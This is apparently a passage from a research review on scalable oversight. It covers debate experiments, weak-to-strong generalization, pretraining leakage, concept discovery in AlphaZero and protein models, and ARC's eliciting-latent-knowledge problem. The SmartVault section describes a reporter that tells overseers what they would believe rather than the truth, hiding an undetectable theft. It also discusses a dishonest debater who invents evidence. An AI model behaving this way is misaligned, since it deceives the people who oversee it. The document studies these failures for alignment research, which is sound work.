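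The leak now takes another form, because the judge and debaters share every concept they need. A story about a stranded spaceman may be unfamiliar, but the judge already understands fear, loyalty and deceit, and can understand a quotation on reading it. The judge lacks only the text of the story. Michael and colleagues had to deduct points for each extra round, because an unlimited debate could reveal the whole story and eliminate the expertise gap. They call this a "limited notion of expertise gap". Khan and colleagues likewise say that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information.

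A document could close the gap between people and a superhuman system only if the system first wrote one that people could understand. The method also depends on evidence that a judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They add that stronger models may have knowledge that no tool can easily cite or verify. Latent knowledge is very likely of this kind, since by definition there is no passage to quote.

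### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, criticise reliance on hidden texts. They expect superhuman systems to exceed people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so they argue that experiments should include such gaps. They ran debates on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and models of equal or lesser ability as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included MMLU, mathematics and logic, the judge and debaters had the same information.

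When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate, even for weak models. When nothing was hidden, debate was better than consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.

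Debate may make up for a missing document but not for missing skill. Another possible explanation is pretraining leakage. The judges had also been pretrained on textbooks and practice questions, so they may have already known many of the answers, leaving debate little to add. In that case, leakage is hiding a benefit of debate, much as it can lower PGR by improving the supervisor. Kenton and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that developers finetune models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. The results don't show which explanation is right.

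Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was then just as convinced when the expert chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. They note that Bowman and colleagues' chat method resembles this arrangement. If human participants behave like the model judges, their success with a chat assistant depends heavily on how often the assistant is right to begin with, which for exam questions depends on its training data.

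Recent experiments with human judges have moved away from hidden texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) probably has the largest gap in knowledge between people and model. Its experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

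Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments, weighting them by confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate therefore helps people even when there is no hidden document, but 57.6% accuracy is only a little better than chance. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88%. The hidden text may not account for the whole difference, because Khan and colleagues also used trained judges, longer arguments and verified quotations. Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy better in that earlier study. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% at a similar threshold in Carro and colleagues' data.

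Leakage is clear when Carro and colleagues replace the people with models. Five commercial models meant to serve as weak judges answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly without any debate. The topics are obscure to the public but covered in the web text the models were trained on. To create uninformed judges, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered average accuracy to around 50%. But a model instructed to hold a false belief still has the correct information, so if it corrects its answer after the debate, it may only have stopped following the instruction. Debate helped some of these models but not others.

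People are better test subjects here because they really don't know the answers, but that doesn't change what the debaters know. Claude Opus 4.5 could argue about mirror life because scientists had published articles on it, and people had already established the true statement in each debate. No experiment in this group tests a debater whose evidence comes from its own discoveries.

The experiments also provide little evidence about training. Both Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues prompted their models to debate but did not train them on the judges' decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by using debate to produce reward labels, with a judge that sees both the problem and the proposed answer. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every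 method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If this decline occurs even when the overseer and the system share the same concepts, there is little reason to expect better results when their concepts differ.

### Why not use AlphaGo Zero?

AlphaGo Zero was available when Cotra wrote her proposal. It had learned nothing from human experts, since it learned Go by playing against itself without studying any human games. Cotra set it aside despite its strong play because winning is already a clear enough signal to train on.

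She also advised researchers to finetune a large generative model such as GPT-3, which she thought was closer than a game-playing program to doing interesting real-world tasks better than some people can. The result should be useful, like good advice or a good translation. She wanted projects to require human feedback, because learning from people's judgments will probably be part of any method for aligning more powerful systems. If a program can reach superhuman performance without that feedback, supervising it gives researchers no practice at the difficult part.

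These are good reasons, but they conflict with her rule about expert data. In 2021, the only models that could attempt a fuzzy task such as health advice had learned from people who give it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human expert data, but it played a game with a clear winner. The future problem involves a model that, like AlphaGo Zero, doesn't depend on human knowledge, but whose task is as hard to grade as advice. Cotra's criteria select for only one of these two features.

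A commenter on Cotra's post objected for a different reason, arguing that AlphaGo Zero really was narrowly superhuman but had no hidden knowledge to bring out, because its knowledge was limited to Go and it already used what it had. The commenter thought GPT-3 might have more knowledge than the average person about almost anything people write about, but show little of it, and suggested that Cotra was really looking for models with enough information to do better than they do. Cotra agreed that her wording was awkward, but wasn't sure that "information" covered tasks such as writing stories. She preferred to look for cases where a model performs poorly because of misalignment rather than lack of ability.

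The commenter is right that nobody needs to elicit better moves from AlphaGo Zero, but the point doesn't extend to the reasons for those moves. The final score doesn't tell a Go player why a strange move is good, and no rule of the game determines whether an explanation is accurate or useful. Explaining the moves is therefore a fuzzy task, and the knowledge behind them is hidden from people even though the program uses it in every game. Researchers have since looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a closely related program that also plays chess.

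## Do AI systems form concepts that people lack?

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned by self-play, so its skill at chess did not come from books or records of human games. If it relies on ideas that no book contains, at least one superhuman system has an extreme kind of latent knowledge, in which even the concepts never leaked. Whether it relies on such ideas depends partly on what counts as a new idea, because people can describe almost anything by combining enough familiar words.

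A concept here means a way of grouping cases that helps with predictions or decisions. It is absent from human writing if nobody has named it, explained it or collected examples of it. Entropy was once such a concept. By 1850 physicists had written a great deal about heat and temperature, but nobody had yet combined them in the way that defines entropy. A language model trained on their books would have learned about heat and temperature but not about entropy.

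A system can go beyond human knowledge in three ways, and each leaves its supervisor missing something different.

| Case | Example | What the supervisor is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A new result in known terms | A fault in line 600,000 of a program | The answer |
| A new idea that people can learn | Entropy, for a physicist in 1850 | The concept, until someone teaches it |
| An idea that people cannot follow | A pattern that depends on ten thousand measurements at once | The concept, even after teaching |

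Weak-to-strong tests on familiar questions most closely resemble cases where an AI system reaches new results using concepts people already have, because the student model's pretraining data covered every concept involved. If the work uses a new concept, a supervisor has to learn it before judging the work. If nobody can understand the concept, people can judge the work only by its consequences. Whether a concept is merely hard or impossible to understand depends on who is learning it and how much time they have.

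### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They excluded strength that comes purely from calculating more positions. They counted both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge as superhuman, so the study covers more than concepts in the strict sense.

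AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations along which the preferred line scores at least as high as a worse line at every move *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for positions in the preferred line and the worse line. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The procedure uses no human labels.

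Researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by using positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The researchers also compared how the network represents positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857. The raw positions showed no such difference, so AlphaZero's games seem to contain something that human games do not.

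Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- For teachability, an earlier copy of AlphaZero served as a student. It had to agree with the final version less than 20% of the time on positions that illustrate the concept, and then improve on unseen examples after training on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- For novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the directions found in human games and from those found in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

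About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares concepts with human games, not with human writing, so an idea that masters know but seldom get to play could pass it. The teachability filter discards any concept that a weaker program cannot learn from examples. This may also remove the concepts that people could not understand, so the study provides very little evidence about how common those concepts are.

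Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or explained anything in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
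| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. A sample of four can show that experts can learn something from the program, but not how often they would, and the improvement could be luck. If the teaching did nothing and each player was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Under the same assumption, eight or more rises in ten changes would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

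Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would almost rule out chance. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, which makes the gain at most about 2.7 times its error rather than seven times. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but much less unlikely than the published error implies.

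A more serious weakness is that no grandmaster studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The earlier copy of AlphaZero was given random positions as a comparison, and it learned much less from them. The grandmasters may have improved only because they noticed that the right answers were often strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong look for unusual moves anyway, and they call the result a proof of concept.

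The puzzles also show how hard it is to say what a new chess idea consists of. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. A few moves later White can sacrifice the queen, which works only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmasters found the combination new and called one of its moves "not natural". Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words carry existing ideas. They avoided this problem by teaching through examples.

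The result fits the case in which AI systems form new ideas that people can learn, at least when the learners are world champions and the teacher can supply a correct answer to every puzzle. Evidence from Go comes from a far larger sample but lacks the controls. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose after AlphaGo appeared, and moves nobody had played before became both more common and better.

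Players have since written books and articles about these programs' ideas, so the pretraining data of today's language models includes them as ordinary human knowledge. A concept that once existed only inside a machine can therefore leak into the next generation's pretraining data once people learn it and write about it.

### Unlabeled features in protein models

Researchers can also look for concepts that people lack in protein models, since their training data contains no human language. They usually examine these models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope each feature stands for one idea, and they check the features against databases where biologists record what parts of proteins do.

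*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) extracted 10,240 features from each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Labels from Swiss-Prot, a database that biologists have reviewed by hand, matched fewer than 20% of the features. No features matched these labels in a model with scrambled weights, so the matches reflect what the original model learned.

The other 80% may include concepts that biologists already have. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, notes that "unknown does not necessarily mean novel". One feature that seemed to make a mistake had found a known pattern, the Nudix box, in a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't mention it, and another database confirmed that the pattern was there. A different feature picked out a type of helix that biologists had already described but Swiss-Prot did not label.

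The share of unexplained features also depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, studied the same small model and added measurements of how the protein chain bends and twists, along with short sequence patterns and position in the chain. *RumiFold* (2026) is about a language model that can predict protein shapes. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a larger protein model whose features GPT-5 agents had described individually.

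| Source | What counts as an explanation | Features explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | A close match to a Swiss-Prot label | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | A significant link to a database label for the whole protein | About 56% |
| Setlur and colleagues | A significant link to a label, shape, pattern or position | 87–95% |
| *RumiFold* | A match to a Swiss-Prot label | 13.7% |
| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction* | A description by GPT-5 agents | 100% |

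None of these figures measures how many concepts people lack. *RumiFold* treats its own figure as a lower bound, because a missing database entry counts against a feature. A language model, by contrast, will describe nearly any feature it is asked about. Simon and Zou did test their descriptions, by having Claude use each one to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves a lot unexplained.

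Setlur and colleagues report the highest coverage among the studies that used statistical tests, but they caution that a statistically significant link may be weak. For their shape test, they also train a classifier on 44 measurements around each point in the chain. If the classifier predicts when a feature is active, the feature depends on properties biologists can measure. Biologists might still lack a concept for what the feature groups together, just as physicists could measure heat and temperature before anyone had the concept of entropy.

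The clearest discoveries so far use familiar categories. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* found 615 features that pick out consistent structures in proteins nobody had annotated, and used them to match thousands of these proteins to ones biologists had already characterised. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It found features for known sources of heat resistance, a familiar concept, and for positions nobody had linked to it before.

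A stronger case for a new concept would need a feature that meets three conditions: switching it off changes the model's predictions, laboratory work shows that it is biologically real, and no short description in existing terms can predict it. No feature in these studies meets all three.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI models settled several famous open questions in mathematics. Because nobody had answered these questions before, researchers don't need to search the pretraining data for the answers. Mathematics therefore provides the best available evidence that a model pretrained on human text can go beyond it.

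The invariant subspace problem asks whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. In December, a Claude model at Anthropic proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a part. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, using operators on them that send every point to zero after enough repetitions. Small adjustments then carry the pattern over to infinitely many dimensions.

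All of these tools are standard. Mathematicians had found counterexamples decades earlier in Banach spaces, a broader class in which distances obey fewer rules, so the model's training data could have included solutions to a closely related problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the new proof covers the harder Hilbert-space question. Its auditors rebuilt the Lean version from scratch, and it passed three separate proof checkers.

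A counterexample from July is even easier to state, and fits in one social media post. Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find it, and it disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials never flattens or folds space locally, in a precise sense, then another such function reverses it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* cites a 2017 comment that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could just write down such a formula.

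The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed by the idea behind the counterexample. He told The Week it "tells us essentially nothing", since there are a great many polynomials and machines can check far more of them than people can (*Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). On this view, the model found a new result by searching where people had lacked the patience to, and the result can be understood without any new concept.

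Blumberg's explanation does not work as well for matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent. In November, an internal OpenAI model proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Half of that result is a lower bound that holds for every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, so searching through examples could not have established it.

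Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which begins with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeated items. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into one, further than the task allows. The ingredients are again familiar, since sorting is a first-year topic in computer science, but the link between repeated items and matrices is not obvious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 9/4 than by a proof of any lower bound above 2.

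The same paper contained a result OpenAI had not announced. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one of the paper's intermediate steps sets a new minimum on the size of circuits that check a list for repeats. Williams called this problem "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s. Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had recognized the step's significance before publication.

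The result was stated in ordinary terms on a public page, but experts still had to work to extract it. This difficulty is a problem for supervisors even if AI systems never form concepts that people lack. A separate paper stating the bound appeared ten days later, which suggests that people could learn whatever idea lies behind the step.

None of these mathematicians describes the ideas as alien. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for anyone to take in, but that doesn't mean it uses concepts people lack, and a person could check any single line of it. It is an open question whether the proof contains an organising idea that could shorten it to something readable. We would learn more about new concepts from answering that question than from the proof itself.

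A language model writes in human terms because it was trained on human text, and Lean accepts only statements that reduce to definitions already in its library. The published proofs are therefore also limited as evidence, since a model could have found a proof using an internal concept that people lack, then written it in the usual vocabulary. Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for this reason, but no comparable study exists of the models that produced these proofs.

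The model can't have learned these answers from its pretraining data, though it may have learned the concepts behind them there. The results count against the idea that a model can only repeat what it has read. They are weaker evidence about supervision, because a program can check a proof but not the fuzzy judgements that worry alignment researchers, such as whether advice is honest.

### Would capable systems settle on human concepts?

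The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by independent alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), gives a reason to expect fewer concepts that people lack. It holds that the physical world has a limited number of good summaries, and that many kinds of mind will discover the same ones. For example, a jar of gas contains more molecules than anyone could track, but someone across the room needs only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict how it will affect them. A machine making the same predictions has good reason to use the same quantities.

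Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). Take two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a summary Λ. The summary is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
2. Either set of observations is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two long series of flips of the same bent coin, and Λ is its chance of landing heads. Λ can be estimated almost exactly from either series, and once Λ is known, *X*₁ doesn't help predict *X*₂. A summary with these two properties is called natural. If two observers make the same predictions about the flips and each has a natural summary, each summary determines the other. This is because the second observer's summary can be worked out from either series, but the two series are independent given the first observer's summary. Both series can give the same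 second summary only if the first summary already fixes it.

This would help supervisors translate between a person's concepts and a machine's. But the theorem assumes that both observers make the same predictions, and a superhuman system matters because it predicts things that people cannot. The theorem also does not show that either observer will use natural summaries. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the wider programme for its lack of experiments and for gaps between its theorems and its claims about real concepts.

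In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue for a related idea, that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when they train on different kinds of data. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above chance, and the researchers left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

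Later tests have given mixed results. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the internal representations of different text models without matched examples to learn from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when nothing meaningful is shared. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but similarity in which items are close neighbours remained.

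These comparisons have the same weakness as the tests they might support. The text models were all trained on human writing, and people chose and captioned the pictures, so the models' agreement could result from pretraining leakage.

AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. This is probably the best evidence that a system can reach human concepts by itself. However, the researchers started from a list of human concepts, and this kind of search cannot find concepts that people lack.

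Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less agreement with human concepts in a different program, a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they call "alien". That label may be too strong, because deeper layers prepare the network's output and may drop whatever is no longer needed to choose a move. A concept can also remain in a form that their tests do not detect.

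McGrath and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Schut and colleagues, because AlphaZero can share most human chess concepts and still have some of its own. Leakage matters less for the shared concepts. If a system would have formed the concept of a software fault without reading about it, then a student that did read about it is a reasonable stand-in for that system. This reasoning doesn't apply to concepts that only the machine has, and whether a supervisor's labels could elicit those is a separate question.

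The evidence for convergence also mostly concerns objects, pictures and board positions. Control of the centre is a fact about a chessboard, and helps any player win. What counts as honest or helpful depends partly on what people care about, so a system that learned only from self-play or protein sequences would have little reason to form either concept.

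## Can human labels draw out knowledge people do not share?

People who label training data can only record what they believe. A model can match their labels by reporting what it knows or by predicting what people would say. These approaches give different answers only on questions that people get wrong, which are the questions where a superhuman system would be most useful. This difficulty would remain even if the system had only concepts that people also have.

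### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. An AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. It can predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

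The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows something that people watching the video do not.

Researchers would like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer. They could add a second output, called a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on cases that people can judge, such as ones where a weaker AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

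Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether that point is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

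| Situation | Where the diamond is | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | No | No |
| Theft that nobody could detect | Gone | No | Yes |

People cannot correctly label the undetectable theft, so the training set contains only cases on which the reporters agree. Both have the same training error, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They still consider the possibility that training produces the other reporter serious enough to need a solution.

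A language model has read about diamonds, thefts and cameras, so the concepts in the diamond question have leaked through pretraining and only the fact about the diamond is latent. The example therefore shows that a model can have every concept it needs to answer honestly and still learn to give a different answer.

### Can better labels separate the two?

If people make predictable mistakes, the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Suppose raters answer 90% of the training questions correctly. A translator that always tells the truth will match 90% of their labels. A simulator that correctly predicts 95% of the raters' answers will match more, so training that minimises disagreement with the labels will favour it. The simulator has this advantage whenever it matches the raters' answers more often than the truth does. It gains nothing from random slips, which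 it cannot predict.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get correct labels for harder cases, and describe how each could fail.

One approach is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label penalises a reporter that copies this observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who would check for all hundred. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

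Another approach is to have AI assistants help people learn more science, so that they can label cases they previously misunderstood. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but they still see a problem. Training a network to make good predictions may take much less computation than producing an explanation people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds might take far less computation to train than one that can explain why it folds that way. People's understanding would then lag behind the system's, and the reporter could simulate these better-informed people.

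The most speculative idea is to search for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, the most predictive picture contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer say what had happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching a machine's picture of the world to familiar concepts.

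These failures are possible, but the report doesn't estimate how likely they are. It uses a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for any consistent scenario in which that training fails. A training method that fails this test might still work on every system that anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues chose this demanding standard because a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

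ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same vault example but doesn't rely on labels for undetectable thefts. The camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers would flag any case in which the system predicts the same picture for some other reason. To do this, they would need a way to tell apart a network's internal reasons for a prediction.

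### What students copied from their supervisors

Pretraining on human text makes both reporters easier to learn. The translator needs concepts such as theft, and human writing is full of them. The simulator needs a model of what people notice, believe and say, and a language model learns one because it helps predict what they write. A system pretrained only on protein sequences would start with neither advantage.

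The weak-to-strong experiments probably capture more of the help from pretraining than the harm. The supervisors are small language models, and the students' pretraining data would have contained few of their labels. A student could therefore have learned what makes a science answer correct without learning the mistakes a small model makes. Burns and colleagues call this concern imitation saliency and acknowledge that copying the supervisor may be easier to avoid in their experiments than with future models.

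Their students did copy some mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The student had apparently learned the right concept and then started to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Students trained with the confidence loss overfit much less in this way.

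Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 out of 100 two-option questions correctly. A student that also gets those 60 right and corrects 10 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes has an accuracy of 70% and an agreement of 90%. If it corrects 30 mistakes instead, its accuracy is 90% and its agreement is 70%. Agreement is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. This happened in a few of the settings where the confidence loss worked best.

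Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This was surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern, including a pattern of errors. The result is encouraging for weak supervision, but it may depend on the supervisor. A larger language model has usually learned more about people, but it has no comparable reason to know more about a small model's mistakes. If people supplied the labels, larger students might copy more mistakes than smaller ones.

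To test whether the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built a case in which the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. They represented each SciQ question as a list of numbers taken from inside a mid-sized model. The supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first part of the list, and the student was a probe that used all of it. The student could copy the supervisor by ignoring the extra numbers, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy.

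They then made equally accurate labels with random errors by flipping correct labels at random. This time the student did far better than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn and largely cancelled out. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student filtered out these random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones, so it recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

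Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a student will do. Burns and colleagues confirmed this on ordinary language datasets by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the number of errors the same. When the errors fell on the longest questions, for example, students learned to copy them much faster.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence after each question in which somebody gives the supervisor's weak label as their own opinion and asks what the model thinks. The student could match its training labels by repeating that opinion. The table shows average PGR.

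| Training method | Original task | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The student had the same pretraining in both columns, with the same leaked answers and concepts. Making the supervisor easy to copy removed nearly all of the improvement. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect of 0.046 has a margin of ±0.108, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

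This is the paper's strongest evidence that a high PGR requires both that the student has the knowledge and that the supervisor is hard to copy. A superhuman model that predicts people well would be somewhere between the two columns, because working out what a rater thinks is harder than reading the answer in the prompt, and the model would sometimes be wrong. Researchers could measure the effect of easier copying by adding hints that match the weak label only 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, then plotting how PGR falls as the hints match it more often.

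Methods that clean up the labels can help. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) improves both the weak labels and the questions in two stages, and reaches a PGR of up to 100% for some models on two sets of maths problems. Mathematics probably suits this approach because wrong answers to the same problem tend to differ. A misconception that most raters share would be much harder to filter out.

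### A textbook full of typos

A LessWrong post from November 2025 compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. The reader knows the language and considers only sentences that make sense, so they reject the typos and learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught them. Similarly, a pretrained student may be unable to learn its supervisor's mistakes without also giving wrong answers to similar questions that the supervisor got right.

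The comparison explains the results on random errors well, but it fails when the mistakes are as well formed as everything else. Suppose a textbook says in every chapter that people use only a tenth of their brains. The sentence is grammatical and consistent with the rest of the book, so knowing the language doesn't help the reader reject it. Many human errors are like this. Raters who prefer confident answers, for instance, will make the same mistake repeatedly, and a student can learn that preference as easily as it learns the subject.

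A stronger model can presumably represent everything its weaker supervisor can, but according to the post, it may still not learn to imitate the supervisor because imitating a system exactly can be harder than outperforming it. For example, emulating an old games console faithfully takes a surprisingly powerful modern computer. A student that is only moderately stronger may be unable to reproduce the supervisor's quirks, but a much stronger one could, given enough labels. The post expects weak-to-strong generalization to fail at that point, with the student guessing which answer its supervisor would approve of.

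Burns and colleagues observed the opposite trend, with larger students copying less. Both trends could hold if copying first becomes rarer as students grow and then becomes common again, but nobody has shown that this reversal happens. The amount of data also matters, because the argument concerns students with plenty of labels, whereas the experiments used limited finetuning sets.

Pretraining leakage is central to this account. If finetuning draws out whatever the student has already seen that is closest to the labels, the method works only if the pretraining data contains something close to the desired behaviour. The post concludes that if the method ever produced superhuman performance, it would have to work for a different reason. One possibility is the network's built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, which would not depend on human writing. Pretraining data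 could also do harm if it included many of the weak supervisor's outputs, because the closest match to the weak labels would then be the supervisor itself.

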